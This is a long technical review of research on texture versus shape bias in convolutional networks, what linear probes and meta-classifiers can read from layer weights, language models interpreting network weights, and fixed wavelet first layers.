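In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) asked whether shape is harder for convolutional networks to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on ambiguous images labelled by either shape or texture. One set showed a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letter.

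The preference for texture therefore seemed to come from training on ImageNet. One cause was random cropping, a standard technique that enlarges a randomly chosen part of each training picture, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area. Such crops often cut off the object's outline but keep its texture. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent.

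Distorting colours, blurring and adding noise to half of the training pictures also increased the shape bias. Combining these changes with larger random crops, stronger distortion and longer training raised it to 62.2 per cent. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent, as might be expected if texture is useful for classifying its images.

Other changes had less effect. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with attention, the operation that transformers use to combine information, left the shape bias at about 20 per cent. Contrastive training without labels gave 37.0 per cent, but training with labels and the same image alterations gave 40.4 per cent, so the alterations probably mattered more than the absence of labels.

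A network can also contain information about shape without using it much. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that usually classified by texture. The probes identified the shape in cue-conflict images 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture 65.6 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent by chance. Probe accuracy for shape fell in the later layers that produce the class scores. The preference for texture in AlexNet's answers therefore arose partly in those layers, and an observer could not have inferred it from the early filters.

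### Why cue-conflict images can mislead

Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a network that identifies the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent with one that identifies them in 80 and 20 per cent. Both have a shape bias of 80 per cent, though the second identifies each cue ten times as often. Hermann and colleagues' most shape-biased network identified the shape in only 38.3 per cent of images and the texture in 23.3 per cent, so more than a third of its answers matched neither.

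The images may also favour texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence across the whole picture receives more evidence for the texture than for the shape. The transferred "texture" can also include colours and pieces of outline, such as parts of a chair. People in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape.

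Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in single images and measured how well they agreed. For the cue-conflict images, agreement was 0.73 on shape and 0.29 on texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People's strong preference for shape may therefore partly reflect how hard the textures were to recognise after style transfer. That difficulty is unlikely to explain the whole preference, since people also did well on silhouettes and line drawings, which had no competing texture.

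Limiting the possible answers is another source of error. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a test that allows only "cat" and "dog" will record that it recognised a cat. When Kim and colleagues allowed every ImageNet class, convolutional networks identified the shape in 4 per cent of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent. The researchers made a replacement set of 6,000 images, with ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as brain coral. The networks scored 46 per cent for shape and 63 per cent for texture on this set. Because the two scores come from different categories, they measure sensitivity to each cue, not a preference between them.

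### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues suppressed one kind of information at a time in ordinary photographs from 16 categories, rather than using images with conflicting cues, and measured how much accuracy remained. To suppress shape, they cut each picture into a grid of tiles and shuffled them. A 3-by-3 grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid also disrupts local shape. They suppressed texture by smoothing fine detail with a filter that preserves strong edges, and colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

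The table gives each network's accuracy as a percentage of its accuracy on the original pictures. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

| Observer | Overall shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
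| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The researchers conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and that better training reduces this reliance. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in training, so they are good evidence for the second claim. But some efficient convolutional designs still lost most of their accuracy when the small tiles were shuffled, even though they were trained with recent methods.

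The comparison between shape and texture is less reliable. Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling the small tiles left less than a fifth of the shape. A smaller loss of accuracy after smoothing could mean that the network relied less on texture, or that plenty of texture remained. Comparing people and networks on the same altered pictures avoids this problem.

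The results are also compatible with those for BagNets. In a 224-pixel picture, the small tiles are about 37 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch fits inside one tile at fewer than 3 per cent of its possible positions. Shuffling the tiles would therefore disrupt most of the evidence a BagNet uses, even though a BagNet ignores overall shape. Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Burgert and colleagues would call a beak or a row of keys "local shape", but it is also the kind of local pattern that Brendel and Bethge found sufficient.

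How far texture defines a category also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on other kinds of images and found that the networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures relied most on texture. Classes in these pictures, such as fields and residential areas, consist of repeating patterns, so a texture detector may come close to detecting a category like "field". Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

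### Does the architecture cause the bias?

In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, Kayyam (2026) argues that the bias towards texture is built into convolutional networks. Their filters are local, and shrinking the feature maps between layers discards the exact positions that define an overall shape. On this view, changing the training data alters a network's behaviour but doesn't remove the cause, so the bias can return when the images change.

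Kayyam tested this with 28-pixel pictures of squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots. Either shape or texture was enough to solve the task. After training, the networks were nearly perfect on pictures of the same kind, but when Kayyam swapped the textures, they classified by texture and their accuracy fell sharply. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone.

However, a transformer and a fully connected network also did better with texture alone, even though the fully connected network has no built-in preference for nearby pixels. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause, at least in this task. Stripes and dots may be easier to learn than the difference between a small square and a small circle that change size and position. Architecture does matter, because a convolutional network relied more on shape when its units were active less often. But the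 benefit disappeared on textured pictures of digits and clothes.

Hermann and colleagues and Geirhos and colleagues found that the same networks came to favour shape after different training, which counts against the stronger claim that only new architectures can help. Their experiments don't show that these networks recognise whole shapes as people do, because a network can score well on shape in a cue-conflict test by using local contours. Kim and colleagues found that success on the test's shapes correlated mainly with success on edge drawings, not silhouettes.

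### Vision-language models

Current vision-language models pass the output of an image network to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. In earlier tests, these models were more biased towards shape than their own image networks. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) similarly found that ordinary classifiers relied less on texture when language guided their training.

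Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested several recent models on a wider range of conflicts. In one, each image combined the broad areas of light and dark from one photograph with the fine detail of another. People chose the object in the broad areas 79.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.4 per cent for InternVL3.5-8B, 55.8 for Qwen3.5-9B and 44.1 for Gemma-4-12B. These models still give fine detail more weight than people do, although fine detail is not the same as texture.

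In another test, the researchers combined the strengths of the waves that make up one photograph with the phases, or alignment, of the waves in another. Correlations between pairs of pixels capture only the strengths. All the models nearly always chose the object in the photograph that supplied the phases (over 99 per cent of the time for the four models reported in detail), as did people (97.4 per cent). So these correlations, which explain much about first-layer filters, have almost no influence on the chosen category when the phases indicate a different one.

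Asking a model to attend to one cue worked for some conflicts but not for others. When the researchers told Gemma-4-12B to use the broad areas, it chose them 56.5 per cent of the time, up from 44.1 per cent. This may be because several of the cues for which prompting had little effect were hard to read from the image network's output with linear probes. The researchers then trained a few extra inputs for the image network and left all its weights unchanged. With these inputs, the model chose the intended cue between 87 and 99 per cent of the time, both for this conflict and for one between foreground and background. The same weights can therefore support very different preferences, as in the earlier experiment where classifiers built on the same frozen layers relied on different cues.

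### Simple features in late layers

Low-level features respond to simple things such as colours and stripes. They can occur in late layers as well as early ones, although people often use "early" and "low-level" interchangeably. In a late layer, these features can affect the class scores directly.

In *Levels of Representation in a Deep Learning Model of Categorization*, Guest and Love (2019) tested Inception-v3, a later version of InceptionV1, on 81 Gabor patches that varied in orientation and stripe width. At every layer, the two main directions of variation in the network's activity corresponded to these two properties, so the later layers retained information about both.

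The researchers then placed one patch on the left of a picture and compared the network's response with its responses to each of the 81 patches on the right. If a layer represents orientation and stripe width precisely and independently of position, the closest match should be the identical patch. The match improved in deeper layers, and Guest and Love conclude that later layers represent even these simple properties most precisely.

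That conclusion depends on what "precisely" means. An early convolutional layer applies the same filters on both sides of the picture, but its outputs appear in different places on its feature maps. Comparing the maps place by place can make two identical patches look unrelated. Later layers are better at representing orientation regardless of position, but they can't contain more information about orientation than the earlier layers passed on.

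The relative weight of colour and shape changes more clearly with depth. Guest and Love used sets of three photographs, showing a test object, an object of the same shape and an object of the same colour. The test object's activations were more similar to those of the colour match in the early layers, and to those of the shape match from layer 13 on.

In one case from the same study, low-level properties may be enough to recognise a category that sounds complex. Pigeons had learned to classify heart scans as normal or abnormal as accurately as expert technicians. They did best when trained and tested on colour images, less well when trained and tested on greyscale, and worst when trained on colour and tested on greyscale. A model that used activations from the lowest layers of Inception-v3 reproduced this order. This evidence about the pigeons is indirect, but it suggests they could have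 learned the task without recognising the shape of the damage.

### Measuring how complex a feature is

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measured how much processing a feature requires. They used a method similar to a sparse autoencoder to extract 10,000 features from the layer of a ResNet-50 just before the class scores. For each feature z, they tested how well a linear probe could predict its value from each earlier layer. If H(z) is the probe's uncertainty about the feature without seeing the layer, and H(z | layer ℓ) is its uncertainty after seeing it, the available information is

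I(ℓ → z) = H(z) − H(z | layer ℓ)

This differs from the usual definition of information because it counts only what a linear probe can extract. An encrypted picture contains the same information as the original in the usual sense, but a simple probe can't use it. The feature's complexity is

K(z) = 1 − (1/n) × Σ over ℓ of I(ℓ → z)

where n is the number of layers. Suppose, with invented figures on a scale from 0 to 1, that the information available about a colour feature is 0.9 at each of four layers. Its complexity is then 0.1. If the values for a feature that detects whiskers are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, their average is 0.3 and the complexity is 0.7.

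The simplest features included lines, watermarks, blurred backgrounds and the colours of grass and sky. The most complex included ears, curves, whiskers and insects' legs. Features related to people fell in the middle, although ImageNet has no general class for people.

Simple features reach the last layers through residual connections, which add a block's input to its output:

output = input + g(input)

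Here g is the processing inside the block. If g adds nothing to a feature, the addition passes it on unchanged. Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. After the third block, the unprocessed path already carried nearly all the information about the simple features. The complex features developed gradually through both paths.

The researchers also measured each feature's importance, defined as the average size of its contribution to a class score. After one pass through the training images, importance was not clearly related to complexity. By the end of training, simpler features tended to be more important. The most important 1 per cent of features had also become less complex, because the network now computed them in earlier layers.

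So some simple features contribute to the class scores almost directly, as well as being combined into detectors for parts such as ears and legs. This helps explain why colour, texture or even a single predictive pixel can serve as a shortcut. But a feature for blue sky could count towards many classes, and later weights determine which ones, rather than the early layers.

These results come from one ResNet-50, and the complexity measure depends on that network. If the network computes a simple property by an unnecessarily long route, the property counts as complex. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this probably happens early in training, which complicates the finding that important features become simpler. The importance measure also scores features one at a time, so many complex features could still matter a great deal together.

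### What a linear probe can read at each depth

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained probes to predict the categories themselves at each of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table converts some of their error rates into the percentage of pictures classified correctly, where chance is 0.1 per cent.

| Input to the probe | Correct |
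|---|---|
| Original picture | 1 |
| Block 1 | 6 |
| Block 4 | 13 |
| Block 8 | 23 |
| Block 12 | 43 |
| Block 16 | 69 |

To keep the probes small, the researchers averaged each map over all positions. The probe on the original picture therefore received only the average red, green and blue values. The probe on the first block received the average strength of each of 256 features, but not where in the picture they occurred. This probe was about 60 times as accurate as guessing, so the overall amounts of simple patterns carry some information about categories, but it was still wrong 94 per cent of the time.

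The rise in accuracy doesn't mean that later layers add information. If Y is the category, X an early layer and Z a later layer computed from X, then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is the usual measure of shared information. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the raw computer code for the same file. The code contains at least as much information, but only the photograph would help a person escape in time. Later layers put the information in a form that a simple classifier can use.

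Broad groups of categories become distinct before the last layers. *Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features* used individual layers of a ResNet to predict the brain's responses to objects, living things and scenes. Predictions from the first layer showed no clear grouping. At layer 4, non-living objects separated from the rest, and from layer 10 all three groups were distinct. This supports the idea that patterns of intermediate complexity can separate broad categories that first-layer edges can't.

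### Unrecognisable pictures and the brain

Experiments on people suggest something similar. Long, Yu and Konkle (2018) used an algorithm to turn pictures of animals and objects into "texforms". *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* describes these as images that preserve local texture and coarse form but lack clear contours, so people can't tell what the original picture showed. The researchers measured responses along the ventral stream, the pathway from the primary visual cortex to areas that respond to objects. The regions that responded more to animals than to objects, or the reverse, had the same large-scale layout for texforms as for recognisable pictures.

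Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* that people can also judge whether a texform came from an animal or an object, and whether the thing was big or small, without being able to identify it. Even early visual areas may therefore carry signals about such distinctions. An apparent response to the category "animal" may depend partly on textures and curves that animals tend to have. But texforms keep some coarse form as well as texture, and telling animals from objects is much easier than telling a husky from a wolf.

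## Can the weights of early layers reveal what a network was trained to recognise?

The exact weights of a network's edge detectors might help to identify the categories it has learned, though the mere presence of edge detectors barely does. First layers that transfer equally well to a new task can still differ in detail. If their filters differ in a consistent way, a program could learn to guess from them what a network was trained on, and several groups have built such programs.

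A correct guess about a network's task from its early-layer weights could rest on information about the training images or about the categories. The weights may reflect the images' range of colours, their sharpness, or whether they are digits or photographs. They may also reflect the distinctions that the labels required. Suppose someone trains one network to sort photographs of dogs by breed and another to sort the same photographs by whether the dog is indoors. Both networks train on identical images, so only information about the categories could distinguish them. Most studies change the images and the labels together, which makes their results hard to interpret.

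### Guessing the dataset from 5,000 weights

For *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues trained about 16,000 small convolutional networks on five image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothes. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 contain colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each collection has ten classes, and the researchers converted every image to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels. They randomly varied most other aspects of training, including the initial weights, the learning algorithm and the number of layers.

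They then trained "meta-classifiers", which take a network's weights as input and predict how the network was trained. One version received only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random position, about 5 per cent of an average network, but could still infer a good deal about the training, including the dataset. They also trained separate meta-classifiers on weights from the convolutional layers and from the fully connected layers that follow them, and found that the convolutional weights revealed more about the dataset.

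A simpler method showed more precisely which we“statistics” help identify the training dataset. For networks of one fixed design, the researchers summarised each kind of weight in each layer with 16 statistics, 480 in all, and trained a linear classifier on them. It performed nearly as well as a deep meta-classifier that read all 92,868 weights. The most useful statistics for guessing the dataset were the 1st and 99th percentiles of the differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer's filters. A row of weights such as −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 contains a jump of 1, while −0.1, 0, 0.1 rises by only 0.1 at a time. These percentiles therefore measure roughly how strongly the first layer responds to sharp edges.

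So early weights do carry some information. But we would expect the images themselves to affect the strength of edge detectors, because pen strokes on a plain background have harder edges than most photographs. MNIST and SVHN have the same ten categories, the digits 0 to 9, so a meta-classifier that tells them apart must be using something other than the categories. The dataset was also harder to detect than several technical choices, and the easiest to detect was how the researchers had set the initial weights.

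### Comparing 1.4 billion filters

Public networks vary much more than these five groups. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) collected 647 of them for *CNN Filter DB*, trained on 71 datasets ranging from everyday photographs to medical scans and astronomy. They extracted every filter 3 pixels wide, more than 1.4 billion, and divided each by its largest weight so that only its shape mattered. They then used principal component analysis to describe each filter with nine coefficients.

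To compare two groups of filters, they measured how far apart the distributions of these coefficients were:

D = Σᵢ aᵢ × [KL(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) + KL(Qᵢ, Pᵢ)]

where KL(P, Q) = Σₓ P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Here Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the two groups' distributions for component i, and aᵢ is the share of the variation that this component explains. KL is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so it measures how well a typical filter from one group can be distinguished from the other group's filters. D is zero for identical groups. In an invented example with one component, if the coefficient is high in half of one group's filters and 60 per cent of the other's, D is about 0.04. If the 60 per cent rises to 90, D is about 0.88. When Gavrikov and Keuper trained the same small ResNet several times from different random weights, D stayed below 0.0006.

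Filter shapes differed little between most tasks and most kinds of image. Medical networks differed more, mainly because many of their layers had degenerated into filters that were nearly all zero or nearly copies of one another. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude that a network can be pretrained on almost any images, provided there are enough of them and they are varied.

However, when they compared individual classifiers layer by layer, they found the largest differences in the first and last layers, contrary to the usual view that early layers are all alike. Because more than half of the 647 networks were ImageNet classifiers, much of this variation may come from differences in architecture and training method rather than in the categories learned.

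The small differences between kinds of image also don't contradict Eilertsen and colleagues. Gavrikov and Keuper removed each filter's overall strength, which is close to the property that had best identified the dataset. They also treated the part of a filter that covers each input channel as a separate filter, so a detector for red against green became two unrelated patches and the colour contrast was lost. Their study shows that the shapes of filters carry a faint trace of the training images. It can't separate the effect of the categories from that of the images, because networks trained on different kinds of image nearly always had different labels too.

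### Predicting the training classes

In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which classes from a single dataset a network was trained on. They picked 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and trained 500 small ResNets, each on a random 25 of the 50. They used a linear classifier to predict from a network's weights which classes it had learned. Random guessing would be right half the time.

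The classifier scored 50.2 per cent when each network started from its own random weights and 84.4 per cent when they all started from the same weights. Those shared weights came from a single pass through pictures of 25 other classes.

The starting point matters because random starting weights can hide the small changes made by training. Suppose one weight starts at 0.80 in every network. Training moves it to 0.83 if the classes include whales and to 0.78 if they do not, so a threshold of 0.80 separates the two kinds of network. If the weight can start anywhere between −1 and 1, a shift of a few hundredths is too small to stand out from the differences in starting values. Random starts also put the same detector in different places. A vertical-edge detector may be filter 3 in one network and filter 17 in another. A linear classifier gives each position a fixed meaning, so it cannot match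 the two. The score of 50.2 per cent therefore doesn't prove that the information is missing. The meta-classifiers of Eilertsen and colleagues worked despite random starts, although their task was easier.

Later studies used much larger networks. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) describes the standard test, in which each network starts from a shared pretrained version and then trains further on 50 random classes out of CIFAR-100's 100. The task is to recover those classes from the weights. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Reference Matters*, improved the results by removing what the networks have in common. They write the weights of a layer as

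W = W₀ + Δ

where W₀ is the layer in the shared pretrained network and Δ is the change during further training. W₀ is the same for every network in a group, so only Δ can distinguish them. In a refined version, the program learns which common part to subtract. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses about whether a class was in the training set, where chance is 50.

| Pretrained network | Raw weights | Change from W₀ | Change from a learned reference |
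|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, trained with labels | 91.1 | 96.8 | 97.3 |
| Transformer, trained with labels | 92.4 | 95.9 | 96.5 |
| Transformer, trained without labels (MAE) | 81.2 | 83.8 | 85.2 |
| Transformer, trained without labels (DINO) | 77.9 | 77.9 | 79.1 |

A single layer can be enough to recover most of a network's class list. But Shin and colleagues used whichever layer gave the best results on a separate set of networks, so these scores are not evidence about early layers in particular. The scores also depend on having many networks with a common origin, which someone inspecting a single unfamiliar network may not have.

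The scores still don't separate knowledge of a category from the effects of the pictures used to teach it. Only networks that learn the class "whale" are trained on pictures of whales. Since all the pictures come from CIFAR-100, the program must be using something more specific than the general look of the collection. That could be knowledge of whales as a category or the effect of a few hundred extra pictures with a lot of blue in them.

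### Language models that read weights

These programs learn from hundreds or thousands of example networks. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that a general-purpose language model can interpret a network's weights without such training (summarised in Ahmed, 2026, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using only the weights, identified the game a small network had learned to play, the shape an image generator drew, and the language a tiny transformer had learned. It also repaired a failing control network by editing 3.5 per cent of its weights. It could not tell which of two language models was sycophantic until it could also inspect their attention patterns.

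The game experiment comes closest to reading categories from an early layer, but the inputs made it easier. The prompt given to GPT-6 Astra specified which input channel represented obstacles, which represented rewards and so on, and the first-layer weights corresponded directly to positions on the game's grid. Together, these let a first-layer weight mean something like "a reward to the left". In a photograph, the inputs are only amounts of red, green and blue.

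Ahmed tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on that harder case. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each and gave Claude all the weights as text, rounded to three decimal places. Claude had no tools and could not run the network. The prompt gave the architecture but not the names of the dataset or its classes. KMNIST, one of the datasets, contains handwritten Japanese characters, and SAT-6 contains satellite images of six kinds of land cover. CIFAKE, which appears only as an answer, contains real and AI-generated pictures.

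| Training images | Network's test accuracy (%) | Claude's answer | Stated confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | CIFAR-10 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, outputs renumbered | 82.4 | CIFAR-10 | 72 |
| CIFAR-10, weights shuffled | 7.8 | CIFAR-10, as a best guess | 45 |
| KMNIST | 97.8 | MNIST | 80 |
| Cats and dogs | 87.7 | CIFAKE | 30 |
| Fast food | 54.7 | CIFAR-10 | 45 |
| SAT-6 | 99.6 | CIFAR-10 animals | 70 |

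Claude also answered "CIFAR-10" for two more fast-food networks. CIFAR-10 is a very common dataset, and the fast-food networks had the same input size and number of outputs as a CIFAR-10 network. For the shuffled weights, Claude said its guess relied partly on how common CIFAR-10 is. A correct answer of "CIFAR-10" is therefore weak evidence that Claude had understood the weights.

Claude was much better at detecting traces of the images. From the first layer alone, it concluded that the KMNIST networks had learned from greyscale pictures, although the prompt described the input as colour. Each filter in that layer has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights, and the standard software starts each weight at a random value between −1/√27 and 1/√27, so two weights can start at most 0.385 apart. If the red, green and blue channels are identical, training changes the matching weights by identical amounts, and the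 gap between them never grows. The largest gap in the KMNIST network was 0.367, which is within this limit.

The conclusion was right, but the argument does not prove it, because two fast-food networks trained on colour pictures also stayed below the limit. Training had barely changed their first-layer weights.

For the network trained on cats and dogs, Claude estimated that the correlation between red and green in the training images was 0.93 to 0.95. The true value was 0.932, but Claude still guessed the wrong dataset.

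### Renumbering the outputs

To test whether Claude could read the categories, Ahmed changed the order of a network's outputs. In the usual numbering of CIFAR-10, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Seven inputs to the last layer have weights of one sign for all the vehicles and the opposite sign for all the animals. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which changed only the order in which the network lists its results.

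Someone who traced the weights from the pixels to the outputs could still work out that output 4 responds to cars. Claude used the weights to find, correctly, that outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 belonged together, but it named the classes from its memory of CIFAR-10 and said that the groups matched the dataset's standard class order. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all nine wrong. For example, it mistook automobile and truck for deer and horse.

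Claude made a similar error with the satellite network. It found a unit in a later layer that seemed to detect dark green and favoured output 4, and it called that class "frog". Ahmed's checks confirmed that the unit responded to green, but the class at output 4 was trees, which activated the unit most.

In these answers, the first layer supplied information about the images, and the last layer showed which classes the network treats alike. That grouping reveals a little about the categories, but it doesn't come from edge detectors. Claude reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the layers between them, so it had little chance of connecting the two. Most of the tests were single runs, and following 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be impossible for any reader. Ahmed also notes that language models specially trained to read weights, using code for the arithmetic,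 have been much more accurate on small transformers. His results show what one model did without such help, so they don't establish how much information the weights contain.

### First layers in shallow networks

A first layer may also depend less on the categories when more layers follow it. In a two-layer network, the second layer computes the class scores directly from the first layer's output, so the first layer must do much of the separation between classes. In a deeper network, later layers can do this instead.

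Slapik (2025), in *Computational evidence for an inverse relationship between retinal and brain complexity*, tested this with networks of two, three, four and five layers. He trained ten of each on CIFAR-10, with the same images, labels and training method. Each had six first-layer filters. For each filter, he calculated

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ is the filter's average activation for the class that it responds to most, and m₂ is its average for all other classes. (He also added a tiny constant below the line to avoid dividing by zero.) A filter that averages 3 for aeroplanes and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Because a filter responds at many positions, Slapik used the position with the highest score.

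First-layer filters were more selective in the two-layer networks than in those with four or five layers. The difference between two- and three-layer networks was not statistically significant. One selective filter looked like a red square on a blue background and responded more to aeroplanes than to birds. A less selective one, with a green line above a pink line, responded about equally to both.

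Slapik also tried to predict an image's class from all the first-layer activations. A linear classifier did best with the two-layer networks, while a search for the ten images with the most similar activations did worst with them. The first layers of deeper networks therefore still carry information about the classes, but later layers have to make it usable. The results extend work by Lindsey and colleagues (2019), who found that shallow networks compute more complex features in their first stage than deep ones.

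A selective filter does not by itself prove that a network learned the category. Garcia-Gasulla, Parés and colleagues (2017), in *On the Behavior of Convolutional Nets for Feature Extraction*, ran other image collections through a VGG16 trained on ImageNet. For each feature and class, they compared the feature's activations for pictures of that class with its activations for all other pictures. Early features were especially good at separating types of knot in spruce wood, which the network had never learned to classify. The types differ mainly in small texture-like details, which early filters detect well. Part of the effect may be due to small samples, since one type had only 14 pictures.

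Slapik trained all his networks on the same images and tested them on the same classes, so this objection doesn't explain his result. Because only the depth differed, the extra selectivity probably reflects the demands of the task. But the networks were tiny and only 55 to 60 per cent accurate. Other tests suggested that selectivity falls as the number of classes rises. A deep network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes is therefore unlikely to have first-layer filters tied to particular categories.

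### An experiment with the same images and different labels

None of these studies trains networks on the same images with different labels and then tests whether a program can tell from the weights which labels a network learned. With small networks, the experiment would take fairly little computation. Each photograph would need two unrelated labels, such as cat or dog and indoors or outdoors. All four combinations should be equally common, so that neither label helps predict the other.

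A researcher would train 1,000 networks to recognise the animal and 1,000 to recognise the setting, using the same pictures for both groups. A program would then learn from 1,600 of the networks to tell the groups apart, using the weights of one layer at a time, and the researcher would test it on the other 400. The random-label experiments suggest that the collection of pictures would leave a trace in the weights, but this trace would be the same in both groups, so it could not help the program tell them apart.

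A score of about 50 per cent on the first layer would suggest that its weights contain little information about the categories, or at least little that such a program can find. With 400 test networks, chance alone would typically move the score by about 2.5 points, so 60 per cent would be clearly better than chance. But a program with that accuracy would provide only weak evidence about any one network. If it is right 60 per cent of the time for both groups, each of its answers has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, compared with 19 if it is right 95 per cent of the time.

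However, a high score could reflect the difficulty of the task rather than its content. If the animals are harder to recognise than the settings, the networks may need larger weights to learn them, and the program could tell the networks apart by the size of their weights. The researcher should therefore use several pairs of labels that networks learn equally well, and train every network for the same number of steps.

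A further check would be to train new networks on different photographs with the same two kinds of label. If a program trained on the original networks could also sort the new ones, it would be using patterns tied to the categories rather than to one set of pictures. Repeating the experiment with two-layer and ten-layer networks would test Slapik's finding directly, since the labels should be easier to identify from the first layer in the shallower networks.

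## Do the learned categories change when early layers are fixed or altered?

Reading a network's weights can show that its early layers and its categories are correlated, but not whether one affects the other. To test this, researchers have to change the early layers and see whether the categories change. Some have replaced the learned filters with ones that stay fixed during training. Others have pushed the filters towards coarser patterns, or towards those of the visual cortex.

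### What later layers cannot recover

Let X be a picture and Y its category. Let Z₁ be the output of an early layer, and Z₂ the output of a later layer that receives only Z₁. The data-processing inequality, which came up earlier in connection with linear probes, is the rule that

I(Y; Z₂) ≤ I(Y; Z₁) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I again measures shared information. The reason is that if two pictures produce the same Z₁, every later layer receives the same input for both. No amount of training in the later layers can then tell the two pictures apart. Adding random noise inside the network doesn't help, because the noise carries no information about the category.

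For example, suppose a network has to separate striped cloth from plain cloth, and the two are equally common. Along a row of pixels, the striped cloth has the values 1, −1, 1, −1 and the plain cloth is 0 throughout. The pixels provide one bit of information about the type of cloth, which is enough to classify every image correctly. If the first layer only averages each pair of neighbouring pixels, it outputs 0 for both. That output contains zero bits about the type of cloth, so no later unit can tell the two apart.

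A filter that averages three neighbouring pixels weakens the stripes without removing them. Its output alternates between ⅓ and −⅓, and a later layer can multiply this by 3 to restore the original contrast. If the first layer also adds noise, the later layer multiplies the noise as well, so weakening a cue matters most when there is noise.

The inequality sets only a maximum. A network can pass on a cue at every layer and still not use it to choose a category.

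### Fixed wavelets in place of learned filters

Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018), in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, replaced the early layers of a classifier with filters chosen in advance. The filters are wavelets, short striped patterns much like Gabor filters. For each scale j and orientation θ, the network computes

S(j, θ) = |x ⋆ ψ(j, θ)| ⋆ φ

where x is the picture, ψ is the wavelet, φ is a blurring filter, and ⋆ means sliding a filter across its input. Each wavelet has two parts, a quarter-cycle apart, and the vertical bars combine their responses into a single strength. The blur then averages these strengths over a small window, which discards the exact position of an edge. To recover some of the lost detail, the network also applies the wavelets a second time, to the strengths, before blurring.

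A ten-layer ResNet trained on the output of fixed filters with a window of about 8 pixels classified 68.7 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 68.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-18 with a similar number of weights. Early filters therefore didn't have to be learned from the 1,000 categories for the network to classify them with good accuracy. *Efficient Convolutional Network Learning using Parametric Log based Dual-Tree Wavelet ScatterNet* (2017) reports a similar result on two smaller collections, where fixed wavelets worked about as well as a first layer trained on ImageNet.

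On CIFAR-10, the network with fixed filters scored 93.1 per cent, against 95.7 per cent for a comparable network that learned every layer. Some of this gap may come from the training settings, which other researchers had tuned for ordinary networks. With only 500 training pictures, the network with fixed filters scored higher, at 54.7 per cent against 46.5 per cent, presumably because it had less to learn.

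Changing the layers above the wavelets made a much larger difference. With a 16-pixel window and a single linear layer on top, accuracy on ImageNet was 17.4 per cent. Replacing that layer with several trained layers raised accuracy to 57.0 per cent, about the level of AlexNet, although all but the last few of these layers processed each 16-pixel window separately.

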